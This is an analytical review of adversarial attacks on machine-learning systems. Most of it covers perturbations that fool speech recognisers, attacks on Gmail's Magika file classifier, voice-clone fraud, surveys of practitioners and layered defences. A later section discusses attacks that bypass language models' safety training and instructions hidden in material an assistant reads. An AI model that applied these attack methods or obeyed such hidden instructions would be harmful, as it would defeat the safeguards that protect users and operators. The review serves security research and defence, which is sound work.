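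Some attackers have avoided the conflict by sending commands as ultrasound, which people can't hear, and relying on distortion in the microphone to convert them to audible frequencies. Schönherr and colleagues point out that this requires an ultrasound transmitter near the target and adjustment to the particular microphone. The attack exploits the hardware rather than an error by the recogniser, which correctly transcribes the command it receives.

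The adversarial examples that come closest to meeting all three demands are still those from 2019. Qin and colleagues' combined attack worked about half the time in simulated rooms, but most listeners heard noise. Schönherr and colleagues' version with hearing thresholds worked in a real room for two of 20 files.

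## Disturbing speech while it is being spoken

Most attacks on speech start from a finished recording. An attacker who wants to disturb live speech must play the perturbation as the words are spoken, and so must choose it before hearing them. Gradient searches are also far too slow to keep up with someone talking. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, needed about two minutes per utterance to make a medium-sized version of Whisper err, and about 25 minutes to search for a perturbation that produced a chosen sentence.

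A perturbation computed for one stretch of speech works poorly on the next, so faster hardware would not solve the problem. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) ran projected gradient descent on the latest stretch of speech and added the result to the speech that followed. DeepSpeech's word error rate (WER) rose from 11.3% to only 20.5%, even though the test ignored the three seconds that the calculation took. Adding the perturbation to the speech it was computed for raised the WER to 100.9%.

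### Three information regimes

In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the utterance x when choosing the perturbation δ. They write δ = f(H(x)), where H(x) is the available information and f is the attacker's method.

| Regime | H(x) | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | The whole utterance | Gradient search on a finished recording |
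| Partial information | The beginning of the utterance | A sound generated while the person is speaking |
| Hidden information | Nothing | One sound prepared in advance for every utterance |

The regimes do not depend on access to the recogniser. All the live methods below use some recogniser's gradients during preparation, when there is no time pressure.

An attacker with partial information listens for a while, needs some time to compute and play a sound, and then disturbs the words spoken next. If the attacker listens for one second and needs another half second, a three-second perturbation covers the speech from 1.5 to 4.5 seconds. Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker learns nothing more once the sound starts, because the sound also reaches the attacker's own microphone and obscures the speech.

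### One sound for every utterance

A universal perturbation is a single sound that disrupts the transcription of nearly any utterance, so the attacker doesn't need to hear the speech. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) looked for a sound v, of limited peak amplitude, that changes the transcripts of most recordings by at least half their length in characters. Their algorithm goes through 5,000 recordings one at a time. If v does not yet change a recording's transcript enough, the algorithm computes a small addition that makes it do so, adds it to v and clips the result to the amplitude limit.

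The finished nine-second sound, with a peak amplitude about a fortieth of the speech's, succeeded against DeepSpeech on 89% of new recordings. It succeeded 42% of the time against a recogniser with a different architecture. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) describes universal perturbations that make a recogniser output the same phrase whatever the speaker says. The noise that Sadasivan and colleagues played to an audio language model was also universal.

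A universal perturbation cannot exploit the details of a particular utterance, and it may have to be very loud to work on unfamiliar recognisers. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) optimised one sound both to garble the words for a speech recogniser and to make a speaker-recognition model identify every voice as the same chosen person. The gradients for the two tasks were almost perpendicular, so progress on one hardly affected the other. The sound garbled at least half the characters in every test recording transcribed by Whisper-small, the surrogate, and in 60% to 84% of recordings transcribed by three commercial services. It made six speaker-recognition models, including three not used in the optimisation, identify the speaker as the chosen person at least 99.9% of the time.

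However, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was −7 dB, so the perturbation had five times the energy of the speech. The sound would be obvious to anyone, though Sun and colleagues claim "superior imperceptibility" for it. The result scored 1.63 out of 5 on an automatic measure of quality, and removing the penalty meant to hide the perturbation under the speech lowered the score only to 1.625.

Ordinary noise may explain part of the damage to the transcripts. In Olivier and Raj's tests, white noise alone, with the same energy as the speech, gave Whisper-small a WER of about 50%. Noise cannot explain the speaker results in the same way, since the models picked one particular person out of 81. But Sun and colleagues did not show that an intruder could give a voice-controlled device a command, because the device would have to transcribe a chosen command as well as accept the voice, and they counted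 any badly garbled transcript as a success.

### Predicting the perturbation

Neural Voice Camouflage, a method by Chiquier and colleagues, uses a network that takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of sound to play half a second later. Training adjusts the network to maximise the speech recogniser's average loss on whatever was actually said next, so it learns sounds that disrupt recognition across many likely continuations, without trying to predict the speech itself. One pass through the network takes 0.014 seconds, which leaves the rest of the half-second for recording and playback.

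The camouflage raised DeepSpeech's word error rate (WER) from 11.3% to 80.2%, though its peak amplitude was less than a hundredth of the speech's. White noise of the same amplitude raised the WER only to 12.8%. When Chiquier and colleagues swapped the perturbations between recordings of different speakers, the WER fell to 35.0%, so most of the effect depended on the particular speech, but even a mismatched perturbation did some harm. Long words such as "remembered" were easier to disrupt than short, common ones. People made only 4% more errors when transcribing the altered speech than when transcribing the originals.

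The camouflage raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec2, a recogniser not used in training, from 3.8% to 28.0%. Chiquier and colleagues also played the camouflage in two real rooms, but they report only a few examples and no overall error rate. The main experiments gave the network clean speech as input, whereas a microphone in a room would also pick up the camouflage.

### Adding a forecast of the words

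Xie and colleagues give the attacker a language model's guess at the rest of the sentence:

1. Record the first one to four seconds of speech.
2. Transcribe them with the target model, a large version of Wav2Vec2.
3. Have the language model Llama 3 8B continue the transcript by up to 15 tokens.
4. Feed the recorded sound, its transcript and the forecast to a generator, a network that produces three seconds of perturbation in a single pass.
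5. Scale the perturbation to an SNR of 20 dB and add it to the speech.

The forecast's only information about the utterance is what the attacker has already heard, but it adds general knowledge of which words tend to follow others. A small generator trained on about 100 hours of speech may not have learned those patterns.

The attack raised the WER from about 2% to 35.6% after one second of listening and with no delay. This is a large effect because the perturbation lasts only three seconds, while the WER covers the whole recording. If someone speaks steadily for ten seconds, losing every word in a three-second window gives a WER of only about 30%.

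But zero delay is impossible in practice, because producing the three seconds of perturbation took between 0.56 and 0.73 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the forecast. Of the delays tested, only the one-second delay was long enough. The table gives the WER for each delay, averaged over the four listening times.

| Attack | No delay | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, transcript and forecast | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
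| Sound only, same generator | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Neural Voice Camouflage, rebuilt | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| True words instead of the forecast | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Gradient search on the whole utterance | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

With a one-second delay, the text improved the attack by less than three percentage points over sound alone. This gain is too small to be sure of, because each figure in the average comes from a single training run and the runs varied widely. For example, after two seconds of listening, one alternative generator reached 20.8% with no delay and 28.3% with a one-second delay, although a longer delay should make the task harder. A faster language model would shorten the delay, but the average had already fallen to 19.2% at half a second.

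Xie and colleagues report a threefold improvement over Neural Voice Camouflage, but the version of it they rebuilt for comparison seems to have worked badly. After two seconds of listening and with no delay, it produced a word error rate of 2.2%, barely above that of unaltered speech. The original caused far more errors in a Wav2Vec2 model that it had not been trained against. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap, since the original kept producing new sound throughout the recording, while the rebuilt version had to fill three seconds at once.

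### Whether the forecast itself helps

If the attack worked by anticipating the coming words, the true words should have worked better than a guess. But with no delay, the true words did worse than the guess at every listening time. Xie and colleagues conclude that the forecast doesn't have to match what the person says. The text may just make the generator easier to train.

The sound-only version removes both the forecast and the transcript of the words already spoken, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A version with the transcript but no forecast would show whether the language model helps. If it doesn't, the attacker could drop it and avoid almost all the delay.

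Listening longer did not help either. With no delay, the WER fell from 35.6% after one second of listening to 20.6% after four, and the advantage over using sound alone shrank from 20.5 percentage points to 0.7. Part of the fall occurred because longer listening required longer test recordings, so the three-second perturbation covered a smaller share of each. But the sound-only attack did not weaken in the same way. Xie and colleagues suggest that text becomes less useful later in an utterance.

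### A ceiling that was too low

With no delay, the forecast-based attack beat the gradient search at every listening time, even though the search had the whole recording and its correct transcript. The search must have missed a better attack, because an attacker who knows the whole utterance can always play the same sound as one who doesn't. Xie and colleagues nevertheless call the search a ceiling and take the result as evidence that language knowledge makes up for not hearing the rest of the utterance.

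The result shows that the search was weak, as it was for the attackers who saw a top score but did worse than those who saw only labels. The search took 40 steps, while Olivier and Raj's attacks on Whisper took 200. Those attacks produced WERs between 45% and 103% at an SNR of 35 dB, where the perturbation has about a thirtieth of the energy allowed at 20 dB. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) reports a WER of 100% on DeepSpeech2 at 25 dB. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, perturbations at 25 dB gave a large Wav2Vec2 model a WER of 45.9% even though they were computed on a smaller one.

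Those attacks altered whole recordings, so their error rates should be higher than those of attacks limited to a three-second window. The supposed ceiling of 17.0% after one second of listening is still low. In the ten-second example, that error rate would leave nearly half the words in the window intact. A fairer test would start the gradient search from the forecast-based perturbation and keep the most damaging version found, which would be at least as damaging as the starting point.

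Xie and colleagues measured the 35.6% directly, so the weak ceiling does not invalidate it. But because the ceiling is weak, nobody can tell from this experiment how much an attacker loses by not knowing what the speaker will say next.

### Other recognisers and real rooms

The forecast-based perturbations transferred to HuBERT, which resembles Wav2Vec2, and produced an average WER of 11.3% over all listening times and delays, compared with 8.5% for the universal perturbation. Neither attack had much effect on Whisper-small. Its WER was about 4% for unaltered speech, 4.4% with the forecast-based attack and 4.6% with the universal one.

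Whisper can still be vulnerable to a sound prepared specifically for it. Olivier and Raj made a universal perturbation that caused a multilingual version of Whisper to mistake the spoken language for Serbian. It raised the WER by 20 to 40 percentage points at an SNR of almost 40 dB. The perturbation doesn't depend on the utterance, so an attacker could in principle play it over live speech, but Olivier and Raj tested it only on files.

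Xie and colleagues also used only audio files and left playback through the air to future work. When played aloud, their perturbation would have to work despite the echoes and devices that made many prepared recordings fail, and the attacker would have to start it on time without a clean copy of the speech.

### Shielding a conversation

The same methods can protect speakers from unwanted transcription. Chiquier and colleagues designed their camouflage to counter devices that eavesdrop in a room. *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proposes countering automated wiretapping with a short universal perturbation, repeated to fit the length of the speech. *VSMask* (2023) adapts the predictive approach to protect live speech from voice cloning.

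On a call, the speaker's own device can alter the speech before sending it, so the protector, unlike an attacker in the room, doesn't have to predict what will be said. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this with AudioShield, which encodes the speech as a list of numbers, adds a universal perturbation to the list and turns the result back into sound. In a live test with ten clips and four commercial transcription services, 35 of the 40 transcripts had at least half their characters wrong. The processing delayed the speech by about 0.4 seconds, which people would probably notice in conversation.

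Listeners rated the sound from this live test at 3.12 out of 5, compared with at most 1.95 for three older universal perturbations. A quality rating does not measure how many words they understood, and a call is useless if the other person can't follow it. The protection also has to last, because an eavesdropper can keep the recording and try again with a better recogniser.

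## Whether these attacks matter outside the laboratory

The case for treating these attacks as a practical danger has four premises:

1. Deployed systems contain models with the weakness.
2. An attacker can find a working input with the access that outsiders actually have.
3. The altered input still works when it reaches the model by the usual route.
4. No cheaper method does the same job.

If the first three hold and the fourth doesn't, the attack is possible but nobody has a good reason to use it.

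### From a weak model to a working attack

Gmail's malware filter met the first three premises in a test that Google had approved. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a model that identifies each attachment's type so that Gmail can send it to the right scanner. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika mistake the file's type in 90% of cases. Google had published the model with the weights Gmail used, so any outsider had white-box access. The changes also survived delivery, because an attachment arrives exactly as the sender made it.

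The 90% figure applies to Magika alone. Nasr and colleagues also report a proof of concept in which malware got through the whole filter. Google has since deployed a defence that limits a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes to a 20% success rate. Changing more bytes may raise that rate, and malware authors do not need to keep their changes small.

The main objection to the first premise is that a system built on a weak model is not always weak itself. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and complete knowledge of their software and models, yet they seldom broke a system at the first attempt. But many of the flaws they found were in the code that combined several models' outputs, so the surrounding software can add weaknesses as well as barriers.

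The second premise fails for many systems because outsiders cannot send enough queries. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked how many queries a system would accept:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
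| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries could therefore run against about 24% of these systems, and one that needs 50 against at most 44%. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both the model itself and a way to submit inputs. Grosse and colleagues criticise researchers for concentrating on attacks with 100 to 1,000 queries, because few respondents reported a query limit in that range. The criticism is only partly fair, because those attacks also work wherever the limit is higher.

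The third premise is easy to meet for files and posts, but the low success rates of many attacks played through the air show that it is hard to meet for sound. Attacks that place physical objects in front of a camera have a similar problem. Evtimov and colleagues found that a video system's predictions varied greatly between frames, and that the adversarial effect disappeared in some frames.

### A cheaper way to the same goal

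The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Suppose a spammer can get 30% of messages past a filter by rewording them, while a computed attack gets 80% through but costs $500 to set up. If each delivered message is worth 10 cents and other costs are equal, the attack earns an extra 5 cents per message sent and recovers its set-up cost after 10,000 messages. A spammer who sends fewer should keep rewording, while one who sends more should switch unless the filter's operator would block the attack before then. Ready-made software would reduce the set-up cost, so the premise could become true even if it is false today.

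Researchers have seldom measured these costs. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A real attacker might well prefer the faster team's method despite the extra queries.

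Plain rewording is a strong alternative to small edits for attacking text classifiers. In Przybyła and colleagues' tests on misinformation classifiers, having a language model rephrase the whole text succeeded more often. Someone who only wants a banned claim to appear has little reason to limit how many words they change.

An attacker who wants a voice assistant to obey a command can play a recording or a clone of the owner's voice. The attacker needs a hidden perturbation only if people nearby must not notice the command. Cloning has become easy. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do* cites research by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of audio gave an 85% voice match.

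Fraudsters can also deceive a person instead of a machine. According to Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, the private bank Fideuram lost 95 million euros after its chair received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a chief executive, then a call in a lawyer's cloned voice. The authorities recovered about 53 million euros. Samoa News' *AI is supercharging money scams* reports that Americans filed more than 22,000 AI-related complaints with the FBI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. That total covers every kind of AI-related fraud, so it doesn't show how much cloned voices contributed.

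These frauds show how much a criminal can steal without using adversarial examples or otherwise attacking a model. TechRadar's *'It 100% sounded just like her'* describes a 2026 study by Fred Heiding and colleagues, who found that persuasiveness mattered more than how human the voice sounded. Up to 36.1% of the 4,100 US adults in the study said they would comply with a caller posing as a relative in distress, or weren't sure whether they would. Participants reported what they expected to do, which may differ from what they would do on a real call.

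Ordinary fraud cannot replace every attack on a model, because some systems, such as automatic malware scanners, involve no person to deceive. Nasr and colleagues argue that computing a few bytes to mislead Magika, the file-type classifier Gmail uses, was easier than disguising the malware by hand. This makes Gmail the best counterexample to the objection that attackers have easier methods. Some other popular examples are weaker. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars misread road signs.

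### Incidents and demonstrations

Spammers have used adversarial examples for decades, if the term includes wording altered by hand. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. One described a label-only attack done without software, in which users tried different comments to learn what set off abuse and spam filters, then shared what they learned.

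Computed attacks by criminals are much harder to document. By February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues had found no case involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that there were very few cases of real attackers using gradients to cause a specific harm to a production system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence of such attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search.

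The Gmail attack was a demonstration, as were the tests on commercial nudity detectors, image-labelling services and transcription services described earlier. They show what an attacker could have done at the time.

The incidents practitioners recall are often ambiguous. Three of the 139 practitioners in the 2022 survey described evasion. One described job applicants who tailored their applications to the software. The other two described recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

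Apruzzese and colleagues also examined real phishing pages. A security company's detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. This is good evidence that simple methods still work. It is weaker evidence about computed attacks, because a page that the detector misclassified with high confidence would not have been among the uncertain ones. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

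### How much silence proves

A successful evasion can look like an ordinary mistake or go unnoticed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists adversarial inputs among the incidents that lack clear methods of detection and attribution. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) write in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that organisations lack practical standards for reporting AI security incidents.

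Suppose victims notice one attack in ten and publish one in ten of those they notice. If 50 attacks happen in a year, there is a 61% chance that none becomes public. If 5,000 happen, about 50 would be expected to become public. The shortage of known cases is therefore evidence against widespread use, but very weak evidence against a few targeted attacks.

Even if no criminal used these methods, they would be useful for testing. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it directly. A successful attack shows that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it. Failed attacks are weak evidence that a model is robust.

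### What practitioners thought

Practitioners have mostly ranked other threats higher. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. When asked which attack on machine learning would hurt them most, ten chose poisoned training data, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. One security analyst was more worried about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware, and said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Yet 22 of the 25 organisations that answered said they lacked the right tools to protect their models.

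In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17.2% of respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was likely or very likely, and about half thought it unlikely. Those who dismissed evasion usually said that attackers couldn't reach the inputs, that the attack didn't fit their application, or that nobody would gain enough from it. These are objections to the second and fourth premises.

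In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that people with a security background were more concerned, but found no such link for a background in machine learning. They surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. None of these surveys shows what practitioners think in late 2026.

### Language models that change between tests

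Some researchers doubt that the field can tell whether defences are improving. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026, first posted in 2025) that large language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Older attacks on images had a limit on how much the image could change and a clear test of success. A general-purpose language model has no single task to get wrong, and researchers usually put no limit on the input. When the goal is to bypass a model's safety training, there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. Without a limit or a definition, defenders have little basis for proving that a defense works. Automated searches for attacks are also harder, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks by hand.

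Researchers often use a second language model to judge the attacked model's answers. If a defence filters answers in much the same way as the judge assesses them, it can score almost perfectly while both miss the same failures. A defence can also look safe by making the model refuse everything, so researchers have to measure usefulness as well.

The argument is convincing for open-ended answers but weaker for narrow tasks. When a language model sorts film reviews, wrong labels are as easy to count as before. Rando and colleagues accept that success can also be clear when an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI assistant reads, because researchers can check whether the assistant sent an unauthorised email. Some of the older problems were also poorly defined, and researchers disagreed about which altered texts keep their meaning.

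The title of Rando and colleagues' paper goes further than their argument, because if nobody can measure progress reliably, nobody can show that there has been none. They discuss the objection that newer models are harder to attack, and answer that typical attacks may have become harder while the worst ones still succeed. Another objection is that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it investigates a real vulnerability or a well-defined scientific problem.

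Their point about hosted models applies to narrow tasks too, because providers can change a model without telling anyone. Suppose an attack fools a hosted classifier on 60 of 100 texts in March. In June, a researcher puts a filter in front of the classifier, and the attack succeeds on only 40. The filter may have helped, or the provider may have changed the model since March. Running the attack again in June without the filter would help separate the two explanations. But nobody can bring back the March model to check the original result or try a newer attack on it.

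An update during a search also causes trouble, because the answers the attacker has already collected came from the old model. Even a drop in success on old examples is hard to interpret, since the provider may have blocked those particular inputs without fixing the weakness. Researchers can avoid these problems by using a model whose weights they can download and keep, but their results may not apply to the hosted service.

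### Protection around the model

Operators can protect a system without making its model more robust. With a limit of 50 queries a day per account, a 10,000-query attack takes 200 days on one account, but only four days on 50 accounts. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. This works best when operators also monitor flagged and similar queries, as described earlier. Evtimov and colleagues also recommend separate input checks, such as rejecting recorded or synthetic voices before a voice assistant acts. Operators can update such a check faster than the main model, but an attacker may be able to fool the check too.

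Layered filters help most when they fail on different inputs. Suppose each of three filters lets through 20% of attack messages. If their failures are independent, 0.8% of the messages pass all three. But if a message that gets past the first filter has an 80% chance of getting past each of the others, 12.8% pass. Facebook's spam system, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, combines machine learning with other techniques, and its early layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on queries. Its decisions are also delayed, which makes feedback less useful to an attacker.

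Confirmation steps rely on something outside the suspicious input. TechRadar reports that in 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone posing as the company's chief executive. The executive asked which book the real chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller couldn't answer. A voice assistant could similarly read a payment back to its owner and wait for a code. This would stop many cloned voices and hidden commands, but it would make the assistant somewhat less convenient to use.

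Human review suits adversarial examples particularly well because people, by definition, still judge them correctly. The difficulty is deciding which inputs to review. Experts had to check about 290 pages a day by hand because the phishing detector was uncertain about them. Reviewing only uncertain cases misses inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence, so operators also need to check a random sample of its confident decisions.

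### What a field test would have to record

A convincing test would take place on a live system with its owner's permission, and would measure the harm itself, such as malware delivered or a payment approved. A changed label is not enough. The testers would need to record:

- the date, the model version and every filter around it, with a fixed set of control inputs repeated throughout
- what the attackers knew, and how many accounts, queries, working hours and dollars they used
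- how the input reached the model, including the devices and rooms for sound
- every attempt, including failures, and whether people still judged the altered inputs as before
- when the defenders noticed, what they did, and how many honest users they blocked

*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how long a defence takes to fail, because a delay can be enough to make an attack unprofitable. Its tests were simulations with small photographs, in which adversarial training only slightly delayed an attacker with white-box access.

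The test would also need a second team with the same goal and budget that could use rewording, a cloned voice or any other simple method the owner allowed. If the simple method succeeded 30% of the time and the computed attack 50%, the test would need about 90 independent attempts per team to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
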